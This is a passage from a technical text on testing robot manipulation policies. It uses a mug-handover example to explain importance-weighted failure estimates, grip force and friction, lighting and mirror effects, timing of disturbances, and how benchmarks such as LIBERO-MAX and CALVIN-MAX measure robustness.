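| Mug | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oily | 1% | 25% | 0.04 | 50 | 10 |
| Not oily | 99% | 75% | 1.32 | 150 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 10/200 = 5%. The weighted rate is (10 × 0.04)/200 = 0.2%. The tester can get the same figure directly, because the robot failed with 20% of the oily mugs and 20% of 1% is 0.2%.

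The correction works because the average of w × failure over the tests is the sum of q × (p/q) × failure over the conditions. The q cancels, leaving the failure rate in use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and points out that ordinary confidence bounds for successes and failures no longer apply, because each result is now either 0 or a weight.

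The 0.2% estimate is very uncertain. For these 200 tests, the bound from Dietrich and colleagues gives an upper limit of about 6% with 95% confidence, mainly because 150 tests provide little evidence about rare failures with the other mugs. With 10,000 tests in the same proportions, the limit would fall to about 0.3%. The method therefore needs many tests, and Dietrich and colleagues use it in simulation. In their example of a car braking behind another, running ten times as many tests cut the gap between the bound and the true failure rate to about a tenth, compared with about a third for ordinary random sampling.

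The weights also have to account for everything the search selected on. If the search mostly paired oily mugs with people who pulled back, the 20% would be too high for oily mugs in general, and the tester would need to know how often each combination occurs in use.

Adaptive random testing and Liao and colleagues' method make it difficult to estimate how often the robot will fail in use, because they run the highest-ranked candidate rather than drawing one with a known probability. The method of He and colleagues instead turns predicted risk into probabilities, mixes in some evenly chosen scenarios, and records the probability of each choice. A tester with a surrogate model can also average its predictions, weighting each condition by how often it occurs in use, but the accuracy of this estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

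The method in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same simulations to find where failures occur and to estimate their probability, whereas conventional methods run a separate set of simulations for each.

### When importance weighting breaks down

The weights depend on how often each condition occurs in use, which the tester may not know. If 5% of mugs are oily instead of 1%, the estimate in the example rises from 0.2% to 1%, even though the test results are the same.

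Weighting also cannot make up for conditions that the search never tried. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that the test distribution must cover every region that matters in the real-world distribution. If the tests include no glass mugs, for example, there are no results for glass mugs to weight.

A condition that the search rarely tries can be almost as troublesome. Suppose dry mugs in dim light make up 20% of use, but the search chooses them with a probability of 0.5%, or once in 200 tests on average. Each such test therefore has a weight of 0.20/0.005 = 40. If the one test in a run of 200 fails, it adds 40/200 to the estimate, raising it from 0.2% to 20.2%. If it succeeds, the estimate stays at 0.2%, and the tester can't tell from it how much depended on a single handover.

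Weights can become much larger when the search changes conditions during an episode. He and colleagues multiply the weights of all the steps. If a program chooses a push on the robot's arm at each of 50 steps and every choice has a weight of 1.2, the episode's weight is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100.

Dietrich and colleagues limit the weights by drawing some tests from normal use. If a share α of the tests comes from the search and the rest from normal use, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With three quarters of the tests from the search, the largest possible weight is 4. The quarter drawn from normal use also gives every condition that occurs there some chance of being tested. But the tester still has to draw a representative sample of normal use, which is difficult.

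The cases must also be realistic. Gao tested an image classifier on handwritten digits drawn by a generative model, and the search found failures in pictures that didn't look like digits. He improved the method by favouring realistic pictures, then showed 20 of the resulting failures to 34 people, who judged only about a third to a half of them to be real. The estimated failure rate was still much higher than with genuine digits. A search for dropped mugs could likewise find failures caused by simulator errors, such as a grip that fails only because the simulated fingers pass through the handle.

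Gao used *multilevel splitting* to estimate the chance of rare failures in steps. Suppose one handover in ten tilts the mug past 10 degrees, one in ten of those tilts it past 20, and one in ten of those past 30. The chance of tilting past 30 degrees is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. To estimate each fraction, the program starts from cases beyond the previous threshold and varies them at random, in a way that preserves how often conditions occur in use.

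Gao applied the method to the vision system of a simulated mug-handling robot, which misplaced points on the mug by more than 4 cm in about 0.007% of cases. The mugs had handwritten digits as surface patterns, so this is not an estimate for real kitchens. Motion planning and execution failed in 0.74% of cases, over 100 times as often. Splitting could not estimate that rate because it needs intermediate scores and a planner either finds a path or does not, so Gao used ordinary random simulations.

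## Measuring contact and lighting as test dimensions

A search program can vary only the conditions that testers list, and testers disagree about which to include. Gao and colleagues, who created the STAR-Gen taxonomy, found that policies generally performed better under purely visual changes than under changes that require a different movement. They advise researchers to give visual changes lower priority, except for changes in camera position. A safety engineer might still test a visual change that rarely causes failures if one of those failures could scald someone.

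Testers need to define the levels of each dimension they choose so that others can reproduce them. The mug test has so far used levels such as "oily" and "glare", which two laboratories could interpret very differently.

### Friction, mass and grip

The *coefficient of friction*, μ, is the sideways force needed to make two surfaces slide, divided by the force pressing them together. A tester can cover a board with the gripper's pad material, lay a piece of the mug's ceramic on it and tilt the board until the piece slides. If it slides at angle θ, μ = tan θ, so an angle of 27 degrees gives a μ of about 0.5. The value describes a pair of surfaces and changes if the laboratory fits new finger pads. *ViTacPhys* (2026), a study of grasping by sight and touch, therefore states that its friction coefficients are for contact with silicone.

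If two fingers squeeze the mug from opposite sides with a force N each, friction can support a weight of up to 2μN. To hold a mug of mass m, the gripper needs

N ≥ mg/(2μ),

where g is 9.81 m/s². The table shows the minimum force in newtons for some plausible values.

| Mug | Dry (μ = 0.5) | Damp (μ = 0.35) | Oily (μ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 300 g | 2.9 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Half full, 450 g | 4.4 | 6.3 | 14.7 |
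| Full, 600 g | 5.9 | 8.4 | 19.6 |

A gripper that can squeeze with at most 15 N can hold every mug in the table except the full oily one. If the arm accelerates upwards at 2 m/s², the required force rises by about 20% and the half-full oily mug slips too. The tester should choose levels on both sides of the boundary between holding and slipping. If a laboratory used μ = 0.3 for "oily", the gripper would need only about 10 N to hold a full mug, and the laboratory could report that the robot handles oily mugs without having tested one that slips.

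Some cells in the table require nearly the same grip force, such as those for a half-full dry mug and an empty damp one. Mass is still worth keeping as a separate dimension because a heavy mug also pulls the arm down and hits harder when it falls. If slipping were the only danger, the tester could replace friction and mass with three levels of required grip force, which would reduce the grid from 216 cells to 72.

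Other contact properties also have units and fairly simple measurements.

| Property | Unit | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of mass | mm | Rest the object on two scales and compare the readings |
| Stiffness | N/mm | Press on the object and record the force and the indentation |
| Fragility | N | Squeeze spare copies until they crack or stay dented |
| Wetness | g of liquid | Weigh the object before and after spraying it |

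If an object rests on two scales 100 mm apart that read 200 g and 300 g, its centre of mass is 60 mm from the first scale. The centre of mass of a mug of tea shifts when the tea moves.

Fragility sets an upper limit on grip force. Suppose a paper cup weighs 300 g when full and collapses at 8 N. With the friction values above, the robot can safely hold a damp cup with a grip force between 4.2 and 8 N. An oily cup needs 9.8 N, so this gripper cannot hold it safely, and the tester should count the cell as impossible, not as a policy failure.

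Wetness is hard to keep constant because oil from one mug stays on the finger pads and makes the next "dry" mug slippery. The tester has to clean the pads and recheck the friction between episodes. If there is no obvious physical boundary between levels of a dimension, such as mug weight, the tester can weigh mugs in a sample of homes and use, for example, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

### Contact with a person

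Whether a touch hurts depends on the force, the area it acts on and the part of the body. A load cell measures the force, and pressure-sensitive film shows how it is distributed. A force of 50 N spread over 10 cm² produces a pressure of 5 N/cm², but the same force from a mug's rim on 1 cm² of a finger produces 50 N/cm².

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, set force and pressure limits for different regions of the body and distinguished brief impacts from contact that traps a body part. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this material, so testers should take the limits from that edition. Although written for industrial robots, the limits are a reasonable starting point for a kitchen robot that might press on someone's fingers.

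The tester can use each body region's force limit to divide contact into levels, for example "below half the limit", "from half the limit up to the limit" and "above the limit". The contact force results from the episode, so the tester cannot set it directly. The tester sets the arm's speed and the position of a dummy hand with sensors, then records which level the contact reached. As with the factory arm's hazards, full coverage is not a sensible target here. The force limits also do not cover scalds, which hot tea can cause with almost no force.

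### Why simulated contact is a weak substitute

*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed the physics of the LIBERO benchmark without changing how the objects looked. LIBERO's movable objects weigh only 5 to 136 g, with a median of 23 g. In a pilot test, multiplying mass by 20 and dividing friction by 10 left the policy's success rate unchanged. By the formula above, the added mass alone requires 20 times the grip force, and the reduced friction alone requires 10 times. On a real robot, at least one of these changes would probably cause drops, so the simulated gripper may hold objects unrealistically firmly.

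When objects were 100 times heavier than normal, with a median mass of 2.3 kg, a policy called Cosmos Policy succeeded in 58.0% of 400 episodes, compared with 98.8% at normal mass. At 200 times normal mass, it succeeded in 36.8%. Much of this loss occurred because heavy objects pulled the arm below its planned path. RoboAda, which detects such deviations and corrects the arm's commands, raised success at 100 times normal mass to 76.5% without changing the gripper's commands. A simulated mass test can therefore mostly measure how well the arm carries a load, even if the tester meant to study slipping.

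Other simulators give different results. In *PiHand* (2026), which trained policies for simulated hands, quadrupling the mass of objects reduced one method's success rate by 11.7% of its original value and another's by 67.2%. *RoboTwin-Phys* (2026) varied 13 physical attributes and found that policies that tolerate visual and layout changes do not necessarily tolerate physical ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the π0.5 policy's success rate on that benchmark fell from 76.8% to 31.6% in the physical tests, while visual and layout changes alone lowered it by at most 6 percentage points. But the physical tests also changed the table's geometry and the camera's pose, so friction and mass may not explain the whole drop.

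### The gap in testing hidden properties

STAR-Gen compares 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy papers. It lists only two, Colosseum and BridgeV2, as varying hidden object properties such as mass and friction. It lists 12 as varying object positions and 5 as varying image qualities such as lighting. The comparison has no column for hidden properties of the surroundings, such as table friction. Gao and colleagues left some axes out of their own Bridge V2 benchmark because those axes did not suit its tasks. They also cite the time physical trials take as a reason for testing only a subset.

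Practical difficulties probably explain some of the gap. A video of a test shows whether the table was red but not whether the mug was full. It's also quicker to switch on a lamp than to refill and weigh a mug or degrease the finger pads. These hidden properties are hard for policies too, since a camera image taken before the robot touches the mug may not show how heavy it is.

Objects that look the same but behave differently make such tests easier. In *PhyDEX*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026) 3D-printed three cubes for a robot to throw into a basket beyond its reach. One was standard, one had a metal insert near a corner, and one was hollow. For the hollow cube, they also put low-friction tape on the gripper's fingers. They trained each policy on 300 demonstrations per cube and tested it with 50 throws per cube.

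| Policy | Standard | Metal insert | Hollow, with tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (cameras) | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| ForceVLA (cameras and force sensor) | 58% | 56% | 40% |

A third policy, DynamicVLA, failed every time. ForceVLA did far better than GR00T N1.7, and Vo and colleagues attribute this to its force sensor, although the two policies also differ in other ways. ForceVLA's fall from 58% to 40% is a difference of nine successes in 50 attempts, which could be chance. The hollow cube had both lower mass and lower friction, so the test cannot separate their effects, but throwing the hollow cube without the tape would.

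In simulation, the same team multiplied friction by factors between 0.8 and 1.2. In the mug example, oil multiplies the dry mug's friction by 0.3, so a test over the team's range would not include an oily mug. About 89% of the failures in their experiments happened before the throw, often because the robot never grasped the object. A low success rate on a benchmark with varied physics therefore does not necessarily mean that the physics caused the failures.

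A tester can also check whether a policy adjusts its movements to an object's weight. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) added the mass of realistic contents to LIBERO objects and used the instruction or the image to indicate the change. Three policies moved differently, but none showed the human pattern of lifting heavier objects more slowly. They were reacting to the new words or pixels rather than to the weight.

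### What "lighting varied" leaves out

*Illuminance* is the amount of light that falls on a surface, measured in lux. For a small lamp of intensity I, in candelas, at a distance of d metres,

E = I cos θ/d²,

where θ is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. A 500-candela lamp one metre above the table produces 500 lux directly below it. At two metres it produces 125 lux. If the tester keeps it one metre away but moves it to the side until θ is 60 degrees, it produces 250 lux. A tester who moves a lamp to study direction therefore also changes the illuminance, unless they adjust the lamp's brightness to compensate.

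In a test report, "lighting varied" could mean a drop from 500 to 450 lux or a low sun shining into the camera. The tester needs to record several quantities to make the test repeatable.

| Quantity | Measure | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminance | lux | At the mug and the person's hand |
| Direction | degrees | From the camera's line of sight to the main light source |
| Colour temperature | kelvin | At the mug, with a colour meter |
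| Glare | share of overexposed pixels | In the part of the image where the hand appears |
| Shadow | ratio of illuminances | Inside and beside the shadow |
| Reflections | number of reflected mugs and hands | In each camera's image |

Many cameras adjust their exposure automatically, so halving the light may barely change the image. A small bright reflection, however, can hide the hand at any room brightness. Some of these measurements therefore use the robot's own images.

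The mug test's levels "bright", "dim" and "glare" mix two of these quantities, so the grid has no cell for a dim room with low sun. The tester could instead use illuminance (say, 50 or 500 lux) and glare (under or over 5% of pixels overexposed) as separate dimensions, which would give four combinations, including the missing one.

Gao and colleagues put lighting on the same STAR-Gen axis as image blur, among the factors that simple image transforms can vary. Changing an image's brightness can imitate a dimmer room, but it does not move a shadow or add a second mug behind the first.

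### Tolerance of light and failure with mirrors

In the LIBERO-Plus tests, all ten policies' success rates fell more when the camera moved (by 62 percentage points on average) than when the light changed (by 30). The loss from light ranged from 6 to 72 points, and Fei and colleagues found that much of the difference depended on whether the policy had a camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT, which has one, lost 11 points, while a version without it lost 27. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of episodes, but success fell almost to zero when all the cameras were blacked out. The main camera's view changes more with the light than the wrist camera's close view of the object, so a policy can tolerate poor light by relying on the wrist camera.

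*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reflections in simulation. It used eight tasks, including folding clothes, inserting tubes and stacking blocks, in four scenes: no mirror, one upright mirror, two upright mirrors at right angles, and a mirrored tabletop. For each task in each scene, four trained policies ran 15 episodes each, and GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot through software tools, ran 5. The table shows success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

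| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the team repeated these tests for WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with matte panels of the same size. In 120 matched pairs of episodes, each comparing one mirror with one panel, WALL-OSS failed only with the mirror in 9 pairs and only with the panel in 4. If the mirror episodes are the same ones as in the table, WALL-OSS succeeded in 21.7% of episodes with the mirror and 25.8% with the panel, so about nine tenths of the loss occurred without a reflection.

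Reflections made a larger difference with two mirrors than with one. By the same calculation, WALL-OSS succeeded in 34.2% of episodes with two panels and 15.0% with two mirrors, while Awomo-0.5 succeeded in 39.2% and 6.7%. Both policies did better with two panels than with one, so panels probably affect them in ways other than blocking the arm. Liu and colleagues emphasise that 50% to 88% of the failures specific to mirrors happened without the robot touching the mirror or panel. Collisions therefore can't be the only cause, but these percentages exclude episodes that failed with both a mirror and a panel.

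The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, so it gives clearer evidence about reflections. In three of the tasks, VPP2 succeeded in 97.8% of episodes on the normal table and 4.4% on the mirrored one. In 95.6% of episodes on the mirrored table, it closed the gripper without grasping anything and then raised the empty gripper, which it never did on the normal table. The study did not test an equally unfamiliar matte table, so unfamiliarity rather than reflections may explain some of the drop.

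The same problem occurred on a physical robot arm. In 40 trials per condition across four tasks, π0.5 succeeded 77.5% of the time without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. Another policy, FastWAM, succeeded 60.0%, 30.0% and 10.0% of the time in the same three conditions.

All five policies in the simulated study had two wrist cameras, which help with ordinary changes in light but did not protect the policies from reflections. The two benchmarks use different policies and tasks, so their losses are not directly comparable. But a tester who dropped lighting from the grid because LIBERO-Plus found it fairly harmless could miss a serious weakness in a kitchen with a polished steel worktop.

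### Success lost or harm caused

Choosing test dimensions by how much they lower the robot's success rate is practical because testers can measure the drop in ordinary trials. To choose them by harm, testers also need to estimate how often each condition occurs and what happens when the robot fails.

Suppose glare affects 10% of handovers and raises the failure rate by 30 percentage points. The robot usually stops with the mug in its hand, so only one in 1,000 of these failures injures someone. Oily mugs of hot tea make up 1% of handovers and raise the failure rate by 5 percentage points, but one in five of these failures causes a scald. Glare adds 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.00003 injuries per handover, or 3 in 100,000. Oily mugs add 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0001, or 10 in 100,000. The tester would therefore prioritize glare when ranking by added failures, but oily mugs when ranking by added injuries.

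The mirror study also shows that a robot can keep completing its tasks while colliding more often with its surroundings. Astra's success rate fell the least, by an average of 10.8 percentage points over the three mirrored scenes, compared with 40.6 to 56.7 for the other policies. But it touched the upright mirrors most often, in 55% of episodes with one mirror and 85% with two. Liu and colleagues counted even very light contact, so these contact rates do not show that Astra was the most dangerous.

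To find out whether lost success predicts harm well, testers would need to record the consequences of every episode along with its measured conditions. For the mug robot, these consequences would include spills, the temperature of the tea, where the mug landed and the peak force on a dummy hand. Logs from real kitchens would show how often each condition occurs, and near misses would help because injuries should be rare. Testers could then rank the dimensions by lost success and by expected harm. If the rankings agreed across several robots and tasks, testers could choose dimensions by lost success alone. If they often differed, testers would have to begin with a hazard analysis and keep some dimensions that barely change the success rate.

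## Measuring timing and human behaviour as test dimensions

A tester can weigh the mug and measure the light before an episode begins, but the person pulls back during the episode, and a timing difference of a fraction of a second can determine whether the mug falls.

### Onset, duration, delay and speed

Four measurements describe most changes that happen during an episode.

| Variable | Unit | Example |
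|---|---|---|
| Onset | seconds, or distance from gripper to hand | The person starts to pull back when the gripper is 5 cm away |
| Duration | seconds | The hand stays back for 2 s, then returns |
| Delay | seconds | The arm first responds 0.4 s after the hand moves |
| Speed | m/s | The hand moves away at 0.5 m/s |

The tester sets the onset, duration and speed. The delay comes from the robot, so the tester measures it, or adds more to see how much the policy tolerates. The tester has to consider delay and speed together. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 20 cm before the arm responds, but a hand moving at 0.1 m/s travels only 4 cm. A laboratory that tested only slow hands could conclude that the delay was harmless.

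Part of the delay arises because many learned policies predict several movements at once and carry out some of them before observing the scene again. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that changes the scene in the middle of simulated tasks, measures how many outdated movements a policy makes after a change. The averages for six policies ranged from 2.0 to 7.5. At ten movements a second, 7.5 movements take 0.75 seconds, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s would travel almost 40 cm in that time.

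Changes reduced success even when policies looked more often. Zhang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of policy and looking interval, and a change reduced success by at least 11 percentage points in every one. One policy, X-VLA, succeeded in 10.8% of changed episodes when it looked after every 2 movements and in 39.2% when it looked after every 16, although changing the interval also changed how many movements it predicted at once.

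Delay is also easy to mismeasure. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, moved a block as the robot was about to grasp it and counted the time steps until the gripper turned towards the new position. The median was 16 steps for one policy and 0 for two others. No robot can react in zero steps, but the count can be zero if the arm was already moving towards the new position. To measure reaction time, testers should therefore move the object to a side that the arm is not already heading for.

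### Triggers tied to the clock and triggers tied to an event

Suppose a person following a script pulls back four seconds after the episode starts. A robot that completes the handover in 3.5 seconds never faces the withdrawal, while a slower robot whose gripper is still 30 cm from the hand faces a much easier case. If the script instead has the person pull back when the gripper comes within 5 cm, both robots face the withdrawal at the same stage of the task.

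CALVIN-MAX defines six such events: the start of an instruction, a 25% reduction in the distance to the object, the gripper coming within 6 cm of it, first contact, lifting it by more than 3 cm, and bringing it within 6 cm of its destination. Most of the benchmark's tests use the 6 cm trigger, which typically fires about halfway through the instruction.

The stage of the task at which a disturbance begins can make a large difference to success. In a small exploratory test of three policies, noise in the camera image reduced success by 6 to 15 points if it began at the start of the instruction, but by at most 3 points if it began after contact. Some of this difference arises because late noise affects less of the task, and the mix of tasks also varied between stages. A tester who timed the noise by the clock instead of by stage would have mixed these cases together without knowing it.

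Pakdamansavoji also varied how long an object stayed displaced, by moving it and putting it back 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps later. One policy, MoDE, lost 4.4, 4.4, 8.9 and 15.6 points respectively, while another, FLOWER, lost almost nothing on average at any duration. Each result comes from fewer than 50 cases, and the increase in MoDE's losses came mainly from 13 cases in which the robot had to stack something on the moved object. The longest duration was also hard to produce because the program did not put the block back if the robot was touching it at the time, which happened in 7 to 10 cases per policy.

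A clock trigger is sometimes better than an event trigger. The sun comes out from behind a cloud whatever the robot is doing, so a clock trigger at a random time represents this change more faithfully. A clock trigger also fires even if the robot never reaches the event that an event trigger depends on.

### Comparing runs with and without the change

A robot that fails after a change might have failed anyway. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues ran each of their 8,000 cases twice. The first run had no change. The second started from the same state and replayed the first run's movements until the gripper came near the object. The program then made one change, such as moving the object, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle, and let the policy continue. Because the robot approached the object the same way in both runs, the approach cannot explain a difference in outcome.

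All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of unchanged runs and lost 56.1% of those successes. MolmoAct2 dropped more, by 13.4 points, but lost only 20.8% of its successes. A weak policy has few successes to lose, so the drop in points alone can make it look robust. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. When the camera shifted, HiMem-WAM's success rate stayed at about 72.5%, but 66 of its 1,000 cases went from success to failure and 67 went from failure to success.

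A drop between the two runs still has two possible causes. The new scene may be harder, or the policy may cope badly with a surprise in mid-movement. CALVIN-MAX separates them with a third run. It uses CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row, and changes the scene during one of them. In the third run, the same change is already there when that instruction begins. Then

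(late change − no change) = (early change − no change) + (late change − early change).

The first difference on the right is the effect of the changed scene, and the second is the effect of timing. Averaged over ten policies, the values were −6.9 = −9.3 + 2.4 percentage points. The policies did slightly better when the change happened partway through a run than when it was there from the start.

This advantage came from changes in what the robot sees, such as image noise, different light or a shifted camera. These changes lowered scores by 5.4 points less when they happened mid-movement, probably because a robot halfway to the block has less left to do with a bad image. Timing made no detectable difference for changes to the position of objects or the arm (−0.6 points, 95% interval −2.2 to 0.9). When Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but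 left the image changed, all ten policies did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse than without the rewind. The rewound runs had less time left, which accounts for much of the largest difference.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with a shifted camera. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of unchanged episodes, 12.4% when the camera shifted partway through and 1.3% when it had shifted beforehand. For the mug robot, a test with glare from the start could therefore overstate the harm of glare that appears halfway through, but a test with a hand in place from the start would not be a safe substitute for one with a hand that moves.

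A change that affects one task can also affect the next. In CALVIN-MAX, even when a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next instruction with the change still in place. A tester who stops the episode at the first success would miss this effect.

### Changes that never took place

CALVIN-MAX also shows how far planned and realised coverage can differ. Across the ten policies, Pakdamansavoji planned 8,870 changes to what the robot sees and 4,900 to objects in the scene. The table compares these planned changes with those realised.

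| Outcome | What the robot sees | Objects in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| The change took place | 73.6% | 52.1% |
| The robot failed an earlier instruction | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| The robot never reached the trigger | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| The program could not make a valid change | 0.5% | 20.3% |

Both groups lost about a quarter of their tests to the robot's own failures. The gap between the groups comes from the last row. A program can always add noise to an image, but it may not find a free place to put a block or an obstacle. Coverage was higher in LIBERO-MAX, at 88% to 97% depending on the policy. Its tasks have only one instruction, so the robot has fewer chances to fail before the trigger, and the team replaced invalid changes before testing any policy.

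Both benchmarks count the cases in which nothing changed in their success rates. This avoids discarding a policy's early failures, but each unchanged case adds a difference of zero to the estimated loss. The loss over all planned cases therefore equals the loss in cases where the change took place multiplied by realised coverage. For four of the policies, the last column of this table divides by realised coverage to recover the loss in cases where the change took place.

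| Policy | Realised coverage | Loss over all planned cases | Loss where the change took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | 80.5% | 4.6 points | 5.7 points |
| RoboFlamingo | 55.3% | 4.4 points | 8.0 points |
| X-VLA | 74.7% | 8.6 points | 11.5 points |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 44.6% | 6.1 points | 13.7 points |

RoboFlamingo looks slightly more robust than FLOWER across all planned cases, but clearly less robust in the cases where something changed. 3D Diffuser Actor also seems more robust than X-VLA, but only because far fewer changes occurred in its tests.

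The same bias can make a harder level of a dimension look easier. CALVIN-MAX moved target blocks by 6 or 12 cm and drawers by a smaller or larger distance. The average loss was 13.4 points for the small move and 10.6 for the large one. But the object moved in 66% of the small-move cases and 36% of the large-move cases, so the losses where it moved were about 20 and 29 points.

Dividing by coverage does not make the policies fully comparable, because the changes took place in different cases for each policy. For a policy that often fails early, most changes take place during the first instructions of a chain. The tester could restrict the comparison to cases in which the change took place for both policies. With coverage of 80.5% and 55.3%, this would leave between 36% and 55% of the planned cases, and these would tend to be cases whose beginning was easy for the weaker policy. Reporting planned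 and realised figures side by side is simpler.

### Starting from a robot that has gone off course

Testers can also start an episode in the middle of trouble instead of waiting for it to occur. *RoboRecover* does this, using starting states from three sources.

- *Natural* states come from episodes in which a policy failed. Annotators pick the point after which it no longer got back on track.
- *Perturbed* states come from adding random offsets to the arm's movements during the first 150 steps.
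- *Human-made* states come from operators who steer the simulated robot into trouble and then finish the task, which proves that recovery is possible. They supply situations that good policies rarely produce.

The program replays the recorded movements to recreate each state and then hands control to the policy under test. The benchmark sorts the states by the stage at which the task must resume (approach, contact, move or place) and by what went wrong (wrong target, wrong pose, lost progress or a changed scene). Nine of the 16 combinations occur in both test sets. If the mug robot's gripper has closed on the rim instead of the handle, the benchmark might label the state "contact" and "wrong pose".

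Natural states are the most realistic of the three, but they depend on the policy that produced them. On one set of tasks, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the states taken from their own failures, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same states. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because each state was collected where its own policy had failed. Still, a test suite built from one policy's failures would be unfair to that policy and could miss the ways its successor fails, so a developer who retrains the mug robot needs to collect new states.

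### Putting numbers on what people do

The mug test describes the person's behaviour with four labels: early, on cue, late and withdraws. Other laboratories could repeat the test more closely if it used measurements instead.

| Variable | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Approach | Walking speed in m/s, and distance from the robot when the person stops |
| Reach timing | Seconds between the robot holding out the mug and the hand starting to move |
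| Withdrawal | Distance from gripper to hand at onset, and speed of the hand |
| Attention | Share of the handover during which the person's face points at the robot |
| Conflicting signals | What the person says, where they point, and the seconds between the two |
| Body size | Shoulder height and arm length in cm |
| Bystanders | Number of people, and their smallest distance from the arm |

Even with one number per row and three levels for each number, these seven variables make 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, before the tester adds friction or light. The variables are also linked. A person who isn't watching will probably reach late, and a child reaches from lower down and stands closer. If the tester varies them independently, some of the combinations will be ones that rarely occur in real people.

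Attention is the hardest to measure, because someone can face the robot while thinking about something else. When a person gives conflicting signals, such as saying "give it to me" while pointing at the table, the tester has to decide which instruction the robot should follow, or whether it should ask, before anyone can score the episode.

CALVIN-MAX includes a simpler case, in which a person changes their mind. The ten policies completed the new instruction 9.4 percentage points less often when it arrived in mid-movement than when they had it from the start (95% interval 3.6 to 16.4). In the 38 failed runs, the policies rarely just carried on with the old task, finishing it only 4 times. The test was small and exploratory, and the difference was not statistically significant for any single policy.

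### Scripted, recorded and simulated people

The simplest way to produce human behaviour is to script it. For example, a mechanical hand, or a colleague following instructions, pulls back at 5 cm and 0.5 m/s every time. This is easy to repeat and gives the tester control over each value, but the script contains only behaviour the tester thought of.

Recordings of real handovers contain hesitations and changes of grip that test writers would be unlikely to think of. But the person in a recording was reacting to a particular robot. If a new policy holds the mug 15 cm further left, the recorded hand will still close where the old gripper was. The robot then appears to fail, although a real person would have moved their hand.

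In *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) simulated a person who can react to a robot as it hands over four table legs, one at a time. The simulated person is a *belief–desire–intention agent*, a program with beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger and conditions under which it applies. For example, if the agent comes to believe that it needs a second leg, that belief can trigger a plan to ask the robot for one.

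A controlling program sets the simulated person's beliefs, such as how many legs to request or whether they are bored. It then runs the agents, which produce a sequence of actions such as "ask for a leg" or "move hand fast". Another program fills in the details, for instance by calculating a hand path that counts as fast. The controlling program can choose the next beliefs based on how much of the robot's code and the agents' plans has been covered so far. The simulator also adds sensor errors, such as a hidden hand or a misheard command, which the team's earlier handover experiment left out.

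The random tests in that coverage-driven experiment never produced a successful handover. An agent whose goal is to get a table leg has a reason to look at the robot, reach out and hold on. Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that such agents are a practical way to generate valid, human-like tests with high code coverage, compared with hand-written tests, random tests and tests from other models. They also found unexpected design problems in the robot's program.

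This evidence comes from a conventional program of 264 statements. For a learned policy, the share of the agents' plans that ran would be more informative than code coverage, because it describes what the simulated person did. But Araiza-Illan and colleagues chose by hand which beliefs to vary, so a full score would not cover any motive they left out. They also keep some random tests, because tests in which the person always acts sensibly don't show how the robot responds to someone who doesn't.

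### When the robot changes how people behave

Unlike the mug's friction, the person's behaviour depends partly on the policy under test. A robot that thrusts the mug forward will make more people flinch than one that moves slowly, so the policy helps determine which levels of withdrawal and reach timing occur.

How often each policy provokes a withdrawal can change which one looks better. Suppose a slow arm provokes a withdrawal in 2% of handovers and a fast arm in 10%, but the fast arm handles withdrawals better once they happen.

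| | Slow arm | Fast arm |
|---|---|---|
| Drops when the person withdraws | 30% | 20% |
| Drops when the person does not | 1% | 1% |
| Overall, if 5% of people withdraw in both tests | 2.45% | 1.95% |
| Overall, with the withdrawals each arm provokes | 1.58% | 2.90% |

A tester who scripts the same withdrawals for both arms would choose the fast arm, which would drop almost twice as many mugs as the other in real use.

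Fixed triggers are still useful for comparing policies. If the hand always pulls back when the gripper is 5 cm away, two policies face the same problem, and the tester learns which one solves it better. Paired runs such as those in LIBERO-MAX depend on this control. However, the test doesn't measure how often each policy causes the problem, so a policy that frightens people gets no penalty for it.

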